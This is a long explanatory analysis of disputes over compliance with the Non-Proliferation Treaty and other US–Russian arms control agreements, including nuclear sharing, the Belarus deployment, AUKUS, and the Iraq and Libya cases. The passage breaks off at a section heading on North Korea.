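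In 1967 the United States gave its allies written answers to their questions about what this meant for them. It said that the treaty deals only with what it prohibits, and that it covers bombs and warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that deliver them. It also said that stationing bombs on allied soil involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would no longer control what happened. American diplomats showed the answers to their Soviet counterparts, who did not object. The answers became public in July 1968, when President Lyndon Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate. The treaty had opened for signature about a week earlier, so many of the governments that signed on the first day had probably not seen the answers.

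The critics' best argument is about wartime. Article I bans transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", and neither it nor Article II has an exception for war. In 1985 the review conference agreed by consensus that the aim of the two articles was to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". Rusk, who sent the American answers to the president, had named the outbreak of war as an event that could justify leaving the treaty, but leaving requires three months' notice. If a Belgian pilot took off with an American bomb a day after war began, Belgium would still be in the treaty and would have received a nuclear weapon.

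The peacetime arrangement is easier to defend. The bombs stay in American custody, and the Soviet Union knew the American interpretation before it signed. The Soviet Union also had arrangements of its own, including a secret 1967 agreement with Poland under which it built depots for warheads that Polish forces would have used in a war. Later practice can help settle what a treaty means only if the parties agree about it, and the Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly called for an end to nuclear sharing. The United States is probably not in breach today, but it is rehearsing wartime operations with its allies that would be very hard to reconcile with the treaty if they were carried out.

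Nuclear sharing may grow. Britain said in 2025 that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and rejoin NATO's nuclear mission. As a nuclear-weapon state it isn't bound by Article II, but it counts as a "recipient" under Article I. Polish officials have said they would like to host American nuclear weapons. At the 2026 review conference, several Western European governments defended sharing as compatible with the letter of the treaty.

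### Russian warheads in Belarus

Russia brought its last warheads home in the 1990s and became the most prominent critic of NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement. By the 2015 review conference its diplomats were saying that sharing, and the training of allied pilots in particular, breached Articles I and II. On 21 March 2023 Russia and China jointly called on all nuclear-weapon states to withdraw the nuclear weapons they had deployed abroad.

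Four days later President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said Russia was doing what the United States had done for decades, would not hand over control of the weapons, and would break no obligations. Russia had already given Belarus missiles that can carry nuclear warheads and helped to convert some of its aircraft. In June 2023 Putin said that the first warheads had arrived.

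It is not certain that Russian nuclear warheads are in Belarus. President Alexander Lukashenko claimed in December 2024 that his country had "dozens" of them. Satellite images of a depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus, show new security fences, a rail transfer site, radiation monitors and air defences, all typical of nuclear storage. But as of January 2026, Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence that warheads or their crews were there. The delivery systems are better documented. In December 2025 the Russian defence ministry released a video of its new Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, operating in Belarus.

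Ukrainian officials accused Russia of violating the NPT. NATO called Russia's nuclear rhetoric dangerous and irresponsible, but Western governments have mostly avoided calling the deployment itself illegal, since Russia defends it with the same argument the United States uses for its own. If keeping custody of the weapons is enough, both deployments are lawful in peacetime. If training an ally to use them is already a breach, as Russia argued for years, then Russia is in breach as well. The Belarusian case is somewhat worse in one respect, because NATO's arrangement existed when the treaty was drafted and the negotiators knowingly worked around it, while Belarus joined in 1993 as a non-nuclear-weapon state and sent its last Soviet warheads to Russia in 1996.

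### Submarine fuel for Australia and South Korea

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection while the material powers something like a submarine. No state has used that provision.

Australia would be the first. Under a plan it announced with the United States and Britain in March 2023, it will buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own with Britain. American and British naval reactors run on weapon-grade uranium. A submarine carrying 200 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, an illustrative amount that may well be low, would hold about seven of the IAEA's significant quantities.

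China has led the opposition to the AUKUS submarine deal, arguing that it would be the first transfer of tonnes of weapon-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state and would breach the treaty. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States reply that propulsion is not an explosive use, that the reactors will arrive as sealed units, and that Australia will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. They have the better case on the treaty's text, since Article I covers weapons and explosive devices and a reactor is neither.

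The worry about precedent is more serious. Any member could now say it wants enriched uranium for submarines, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors eventually. Much depends on the arrangement Australia must make with the IAEA for checking that the fuel stays in the submarines.

In November 2025 the United States also endorsed South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines, and promised to work with it on obtaining fuel. South Korea says it wants uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which would be much less useful for a bomb. But it admitted in 2004 to secret enrichment experiments, so inspectors will want to look closely.

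### The waiver for India

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their export rules. From 1992 the group required customers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, which shut out India. In September 2008, at American urging and with Russian support, the group's 45 members agreed to exempt India. India pledged to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on testing.

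India is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT's definition, and Article I forbids helping such a state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. Critics argue that imported uranium for India's power stations frees its own scarce uranium for bombs. The waiver also went against a 1995 review conference decision that new supply contracts should require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear material. The waiver's defenders reply that the exports themselves are inspected, and that this is all Article III literally requires of the seller.

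The size of the arsenals does not settle whether the waiver breached the treaty. India had 90 to 110 warheads in 2013, by Kristensen and Norris's estimate, and has about 190 now. Pakistan, which got no waiver, went from between 100 and 120 to about 170. India's arsenal has grown faster, as the critics would expect, but Pakistan's grew too without the same access to imports, so the waiver can't be the main cause. The charge of breach is weak without evidence that a supplier meant to help India build weapons, and that is hard to show. The waiver did damage the treaty's bargain, because it gave a state that never joined the civilian trade that members had given up the bomb to obtain.

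### Has Russia helped North Korea's weapons programme?

American and South Korean officials say that Russia is giving North Korea military technology in return for its help in Ukraine. Parts of this claim are well supported. The 11 governments that now monitor the sanctions reported in May 2025 that Russia had supplied air-defence systems and jamming equipment, and had passed on battlefield data that helped North Korea improve its ballistic missiles.

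None of that concerns warheads. Under the interpretation the United States gave its allies in 1967, the NPT does not cover missiles, so helping with them does not breach Article I. It does breach Security Council resolutions that Russia voted for.

Evidence of nuclear help is much weaker. In September 2025 the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo reported, citing government sources, that Russia had sent North Korea two or three reactor modules from retired submarines. South Korean officials said they were still checking. Even if the report is right, a submarine reactor is not a weapon, so Article I would apply only if the transfer helped North Korea to make one. North Korea had also conducted six nuclear tests before this cooperation began, so it may not need much help with basic warhead design. Moscow says that its cooperation with Pyongyang is lawful.

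If proof appeared that Russia had helped North Korea with warheads, the uncertainty about North Korea's membership would not excuse Russia, because Article I forbids assistance to "any" non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it belongs to the treaty.

### Who could decide

| Charge | Who makes it | Reply | Who could rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and Russia have failed to negotiate disarmament | Non-aligned states, Iran, the Marshall Islands | Large cuts since the Cold War; others block talks | The ICJ, if the accused agrees |
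| NATO nuclear sharing | Russia, China, non-aligned states | The bombs stay in American custody; Moscow knew in 1967 | The ICJ, if the accused agrees |
| Russian weapons in Belarus | Ukraine | Russia keeps control, as the United States does | The ICJ, if the accused agrees |
| Submarine fuel for Australia | China | Propulsion is not an explosive use | The IAEA Board, on safeguards only |
| The waiver for India | Some non-aligned governments and disarmament groups | The exports are under safeguards | Nobody has taken it to a court; the suppliers set their own rules |
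| Russian help to North Korea | The United States, South Korea | The cooperation is lawful | The Security Council, where Russia has a veto |

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the consent of the accused state, by a vote in which no state has a veto. It did so before the 1996 opinion and again on climate change, where the court answered in July 2025. It could ask the court directly what Article VI means or whether nuclear sharing is legal, which would meet Ford's complaint that nobody had asked in 1996. The opinion would still not be binding, and if the question covered sharing in general, the court would have to consider the bombs in Italy as well as the depot at Asipovichy.

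## Which other nuclear agreements have the United States and Russia left or broken, and why?

The United States and Russia have both abandoned other arms control agreements, though no court has ruled on whether they have broken the NPT. Since 2002 the United States has withdrawn from three treaties with Russia, on missile defence, medium-range missiles and observation flights. Russia followed it out of the flights treaty, suspended its participation in New START and cancelled its ratification of a ban on nuclear tests. Russia also invaded Ukraine, breaking the promise not to attack that it made when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil.

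### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A nationwide missile defence threatened that balance, because a country that could shoot down a weakened counter-attack might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty therefore banned such defences. A 1974 amendment limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty banned all interceptors based in space, at sea or on aircraft.

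On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In the diplomatic note, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States argued that "state and non-state entities" were seeking weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and that it had to develop defences the treaty did not allow. It did not accuse Russia of anything, but pointed out that the original treaty partner, the Soviet Union, no longer existed.

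Putin answered the same day in a statement that Russia's ambassador sent to the United Nations (Lavrov's *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). He accepted that the treaty allowed either party to withdraw, but called the decision "mistaken". He also said it did not threaten Russia, which could already get past missile defences. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement and agreed that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

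The day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. That agreement, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. When the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, it listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty among the events that would entitle Russia to leave, as Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) shows. START II had never entered into force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The two countries kept observing the older START I, and in May 2002 they signed a short treaty limiting each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads.

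Putin's view of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had changed by March 2018, when he presented new strategic weapons as Russia's response, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. They included the Poseidon torpedo and the nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia tested in 2025. He may have played down his worries in 2001 because he wanted a new treaty, or exaggerated them in 2018 to justify weapons he wanted anyway. By 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors guarding its territory, far too few to stop a Russian attack and fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at one site. Russia's longer-term worry about American missile defense is more credible, since in January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a shield with interceptors in orbit, which the treaty would have banned.

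### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including those with conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001.

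In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, keeping those flights under 500 km. Each set of tests looked legal on its own, but together, he said, they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

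Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly only 480 km. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés, but American officials stayed away, and a canister does not reveal how far a missile can fly. Russia also argued that the American missile-defence base in Romania used a banned launcher, because warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type.

In December 2018 NATO's members backed the American finding that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. On 2 February 2019 the United States stopped observing the treaty, arguing that a serious breach by one side releases the other, and gave six months' notice under the exit clause. Russia stopped observing it too, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. The launcher was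 from the same family as those at the American missile-defence site in Romania, which Russia had complained about, though the Pentagon said the Romanian system was different and purely defensive.

Russia probably did violate the INF Treaty, although Washington never published its intelligence. Public evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. An unnamed senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had fired it 23 times since August, and a Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 km. China was another American motive for leaving the treaty. Trump complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific had estimated that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have broken the treaty's limits.

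Since the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended, both countries have fielded weapons of the kind it banned. In 2024 the United States took a launcher for medium-range missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, covered military activity in general, not only nuclear forces. Its 34 members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice, with cameras of an agreed quality, and any member could obtain the pictures. This mattered most to governments without good satellites of their own.

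In May 2020 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over and photograph each other's territory, citing Russian violations. Russia had capped the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, at 500 km. It also refused flights within 10 km of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. The treaty barred flights within 10 km of the border with a non-member state, so Russia's justification depended on whether the two regions were states. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said Russia appeared to be using the pictures to choose targets in the United States and Europe. Russia denied violating the treaty and said a long Polish flight over Kaliningrad had disrupted air traffic.

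These restrictions were real, but they affected only a small part of Russia. Several European governments shared the American complaints but regretted the decision to leave. After the United States left on 22 November 2020, Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left on 18 December 2021.

### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It opened for signature in September 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and nine of them have not. The United States signed on the first day, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval needed 67 votes in favor. Opponents argued that inspectors could miss small tests and that the country might one day need to test again.

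Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, Russia said it wanted the same status as the United States and would not test unless the United States did so first. Russia remains a signatory. Under international law, countries that have signed the treaty must still uphold it (Landay and Lewis, 2026, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*).

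On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (Giacomo, 2025) reported that three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now. Stephen Rademaker, a former American arms control official, had already argued in *#WTH A new nuclear arms race?* that critics should look more carefully at Trump's words.

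As of early December 2026, neither country is confirmed to have resumed explosive nuclear testing. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told senators in March that the government had made no decision, but he did not rule out full underground explosions. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, cites an internal February plan for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, to carry out Trump's order by the end of 2028. The underground blast in Nevada on 30 September used chemical explosives, according to the NNSA (2026). Kommersant reported in September that Russia says it is keeping its own moratorium but has ordered preparations at its Arctic test site, Novaya Zemlya, as a precaution. The last confirmed nuclear explosion was North Korea's test of September 2017. Spaulding (2026),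 in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, calculated that on 14 January 2026 this became the longest gap between nuclear explosions since 1945.

The United States says Russia and China have already been testing in secret. Both countries deny it. The most specific charge is that China set off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. American officials have said a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded the equivalent of 10 tons of TNT, while DiNanno put Chinese test yields in the "hundreds of tons".

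Both figures could be right if China muffled the explosion by firing it in a large underground chamber, as the Nevada experiment simulated. In 1966 the United States fired a 380-ton device in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock. With the same muffling, an explosion that looked like 10 tons would have been about 700 tons. But by the formula used earlier for North Korea's tests, 10 tons corresponds to a magnitude of only about 3, which small earthquakes and mining blasts often reach. Kimball reports that neither the test-ban organisation nor independent seismologists found the data conclusive. On-site inspections could help, but they are not available until the test-ban treaty enters into force.

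DiNanno argues that not testing puts the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". The American laboratories judge that they can keep the arsenal reliable without explosions, which suggests otherwise. The United States has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, so its rivals would probably learn more from new rounds of testing than it would. Putin has said Russia would test if the United States did.

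### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit bases, and the two governments exchanged data on their forces. The treaty did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

The pandemic interrupted the inspections in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States, and in January 2023 Washington declared Russia in violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) also dates the stop to 2020, but Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) describes Russia halting the inspections in 2023.

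On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine to strike Russian bomber bases. He also wanted any return to the treaty to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. The treaty had no provision for suspension. The United States called the move legally invalid, then stopped sharing its own data. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

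New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating, and wanted a new one that included China. DiNanno said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" in 2026.

New START's limits could have continued after the treaty expired. When START ran out in December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect, the two governments agreed to carry on in its spirit. Russia offered to do something similar with New START's limits, but the United States declined. The offer would not have restored inspections, however, which weakens Russia's case.

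Nothing has replaced New START. In August 2026 a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a declaration released by China and Russia, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, and pledged dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). But the declaration set no deadline or format for talks and did not commit them to a new treaty (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). China's agreement to discuss nuclear risks is a small advance on its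 position in the spring, when it said it had "no interest" in the American proposal.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had between them. About 1,240 were on 176 long-range missiles, and the rest were for bombers. There were also thousands of short-range weapons, which had been moved to Russia by May 1992.

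That month Ukraine promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but its parliament wanted compensation and security promises first. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads, and that the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles. Ukraine joined the treaty on 5 December 1994, and the last warheads left the country in 1996.

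On the day Ukraine joined, the United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum with it in Budapest. The three promised to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
3. refrain from economic coercion;
4. seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
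5. not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state;
6. consult if questions arose about these commitments.

The English text calls these "assurances". American diplomats distinguished an assurance, which is mainly a promise about a state's own conduct, from a guarantee, which commits a state to defend another, as NATO's members are committed to defend each other. Washington refused to give Ukraine a guarantee. The Ukrainian and Russian versions nevertheless use a word that normally means "guarantee", so many Ukrainians understandably remember a stronger promise. According to Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part, the Americans had it put on the record that the word carried the English sense of "assurance".

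Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Both actions plainly broke its promises on borders and force. Putin argued in March 2014 that the overthrow of Ukraine's president had created a new state, with which Russia had no signed agreement. But a change of government does not cancel a country's agreements. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which leaves out most of the text.

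The United States and Britain kept their narrow promises under the Budapest Memorandum. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, the American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. Washington and London had to go to the Security Council only if someone used nuclear weapons, and Russia vetoed the draft resolutions on Crimea and the 2022 invasion. The memorandum did not oblige them to send troops or weapons, but both later gave Ukraine far more help than it required.

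John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons on its territory because Russia might one day attack and nobody else would defend it. Ukraine had physical possession of the missiles and had built some of them at a plant in Dnipro. Given time, its engineers might have been able to replace the control systems.

In 1994, however, Ukraine had no working deterrent. Moscow held the launch codes. The long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States and poorly suited to nearby targets, although the bombers' cruise missiles would have been more useful. Ukraine had no plants to enrich uranium, separate plutonium or make warheads, and the warheads needed regular servicing in Russia. It also depended on Russia for reactor fuel. Prices in Ukraine had risen about a hundredfold in 1993.

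Ukraine therefore gave up the option of building a nuclear deterrent, not an arsenal it could have used. Building a deterrent would have taken years, within reach of the Russian army and under pressure from Washington. Ukraine's leaders made a reasonable choice given what they knew. A finished deterrent might well have prevented the invasions, but nobody can know whether Ukraine would have survived the attempt to build it.

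### The reasons side by side

The table sets out the main reasons each government gave. A dash means that the reason did not feature prominently.

| Act | Cheating by the other side | Threat from a third state | New technology | Hostile conduct | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leaves the ABM Treaty, 2002 | — | "Rogue states" and terrorists | Spread of missiles; need for new defences | — | Soviet Union no longer existed |
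| US leaves INF, 2019 | 9M729 missile | China, in Trump's remarks | — | — | — |
| US leaves Open Skies, 2020 | Limits on flights | — | — | Alleged use of pictures for targeting | — |
| Russia leaves Open Skies, 2021 | — | — | — | — | US exit; fear that allies would share pictures |
| Russia revokes CTBT ratification, 2023 | — | — | — | — | US never ratified |
| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | — | British and French weapons | — | Western support for Ukraine | — |
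| US lets New START lapse, 2026 | Russian violations | China's build-up | — | — | Short-range weapons not covered |
| Russia breaks the Budapest promises, 2014 | — | — | — | — | Ukraine had become "a new state" |
| North Korea leaves the NPT, 2003 | US broke the 1994 deal | — | — | American threats; biased inspectors | — |

North Korea's reasons for withdrawing from the NPT most resemble Russia's for suspending New START. Both governments said that the United States was trying to defeat or destroy them and that inspections served that purpose. Both also claimed a status that their treaty did not provide for, North Korea when it "suspended" its withdrawal in 1993 and Russia when it "suspended" its participation in 2023.

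American governments have relied more on complaints about third states to justify withdrawal, which North Korea did not do. They could cite China or Iran because the agreements they were leaving limited only the United States and Russia. Such a complaint would be harder to make about the NPT, which covers nearly every country, though a member could still cite a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty or a neighbour caught cheating.

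The United States gave the full six months' notice before leaving the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and Russia did the same for Open Skies, while North Korea gave only one day's notice before leaving the NPT. The longer notice did not save any of those treaties, and Russia never accepted the charge that its missile violated the INF Treaty.

The exit clause best explains the end of the ABM Treaty, because nobody alleged a breach and the United States simply preferred to build defences. The United States also used an exit clause to leave the INF Treaty, but mainly because of a Russian breach, which no neutral inspector had verified because inspections had ended before the tests began. Open Skies is a similar but weaker case, because Russia admitted most of the restrictions and disputed only whether they were legal.

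New START expired on schedule, but Russia had already stopped the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, and Washington then turned down an offer to keep the treaty's limits. The test ban has not ended, and both countries still say they are not conducting nuclear explosions, although neither is a full party to it.

The Budapest Memorandum had no exit clause or expiry date, and no body to judge a breach. Russia never announced that it was leaving the agreement, and in 2016 Lavrov still insisted that Russia had not violated it.

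## How were Iraq, Libya and Syria caught, and what followed?

Iraq, Libya and Syria had all joined the NPT by 1975, and all three signed safeguards agreements. They never gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, but they then worked in secret on ways to make bomb material, and routine inspections exposed none of them.

| | Who detected the breach | How long it had run | What stopped it | What the treaty's machinery did |
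|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A defector, American intelligence and inspectors with emergency powers | About nine years | The 1991 war, then demolition ordered by the Security Council | Kept track of declared fuel but missed the enrichment work |
| Libya | American and British intelligence | About 20 years, the last six buying from the Khan network | A deal with Washington and London | Checked the disarmament afterwards |
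| Syria | Israeli and American intelligence | About six years of construction | An Israeli air strike | Found a breach four years later and closed the case in 2026 |

### Osirak

In the 1970s Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from France, which called it Osirak. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, traces the "Begin doctrine" to this attack. Under this policy, named after then Prime Minister Menachem Begin, Israel lets no adversary in the region acquire a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike but imposed no penalty on Israel.

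Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq never got a bomb, and that an Iraq with a working reactor might have had one when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. It ran on highly enriched uranium, which yields very little plutonium, so Iraq would have had to surround the core with natural uranium while French technicians worked on site and IAEA inspectors visited.

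The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer goes further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), arguing from Iraqi scientists' accounts that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it. Within months Saddam Hussein had released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead secret work on enrichment. The scientists may prefer a story in which Israel provoked them, however, and Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam had talked before 1981 of how a bomb would help him fight Israel. So he probably wanted a weapon already. The strike closed off an unpromising plutonium route, but it also gave him a reason to spend heavily on enrichment at sites inspectors did not visit.

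### Nine years beside the inspectors

Iraq relied mainly on an old enrichment device, the calutron, which turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and bends it with a magnet. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than uranium-238, so it curves more tightly and lands in a separate collector. The United States used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely dropped them because they consume so much electricity. Export controls concentrated on centrifuges, so orders for big magnets attracted less attention. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, with help from German engineers.

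Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. They checked the research reactors and their fuel against Iraq's declaration, and Iraq had declared nothing in the neighbouring buildings. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power on a suspected secret site. The main calutron plant was at a separate site, Tarmiya. Under the rules of the time, a state normally had to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so Iraq could lawfully have spent years building Tarmiya without reporting it.

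Western intelligence agencies did little better. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. The Security Council's ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave the IAEA far wider powers than any safeguards agreement does. After a defector described the calutrons, inspectors searched for them and in late June photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July. In August, the Security Council declared that Iraq had violated the NPT itself.

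By then Iraq had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait, it had also planned to get a bomb sooner by using the safeguarded, highly enriched fuel for its research reactors before inspectors noticed. Inspectors found the fuel still in place in November 1990, and the bombing ended the plan two months later. Outsiders learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Safeguards on declared fuel had held Iraq back to some extent, since it left that fuel alone for most of the 1980s and took a much slower route. But visits every six months were too far apart to stop a government that had decided to take the risk.

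The inspectors dismantled the programme during the 1990s. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, partly on the claim that Iraq had resumed the programme. An American-led search team later concluded that it had ended in 1991.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA Board tightened its rules in February 1992, soon after the discoveries in Iraq. It asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build one. It also confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites and use intelligence from governments, as Blix did in North Korea a year later.

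Other changes needed new legal authority. The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997, and it changes three things.

1. A state must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment.
2. Inspectors can visit any place on a declared site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection.
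3. They can take environmental samples at other locations, because uranium processing usually leaves particles that last for years.

With these powers, inspectors could have entered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, because the agency would first have needed a reason to look there. The protocol does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and states can protect commercial and military secrets during a visit. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, including Iraq in 2012, but Syria still has not.

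### Libya's purchases

Libya did undeclared nuclear work from the early 1980s but made little progress. In 1997 it began buying from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who also supplied North Korea. It received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. In 2000 it received two centrifuges of a better model, and then ordered 10,000 of them. It also bought uranium gas and drawings of a warhead.

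At about 5 SWU a year each, the 10,000 centrifuges Libya ordered could have enriched enough uranium for some nine significant quantities a year. Libya was nowhere near that capacity, because most of the order never arrived and it had run only small groups of machines. The purchases show how far a state with little expertise could hope to get with money. They also show how little inspectors would see, since Libya's only important declared site was a small Soviet-built research centre.

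American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys offered to discuss weapons with the British. In October, while the talks continued, the Americans and their allies diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to Italy and removed crates of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The IAEA learned of the talks only after they had ended.

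Participants and observers disagree about why Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. Former Clinton administration officials reply that Libya had offered to discuss its weapons in 1999 because it wanted sanctions lifted. The offer suggests that sanctions mattered, but Libya ordered the 10,000 centrifuges after making it. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, may have meant to trade the programme away, or he may have been keeping both options open. The capture of the shipment on the *BBC China* then made denial pointless. Sanctions probably explain why he wanted a deal, while the invasion of Iraq and the captured shipment better explain why he agreed to one in 2003. The programme's slow progress also made it easier to give up.

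The treaty's institutions played a useful role afterwards. Inspectors checked Libya's account against records and samples. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council for information only, and praised its cooperation. American aircraft and ships took the equipment away. Evidence from Libya helped to expose Khan, who had confessed on Pakistani television in February. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya that year.

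### The lesson North Korea drew

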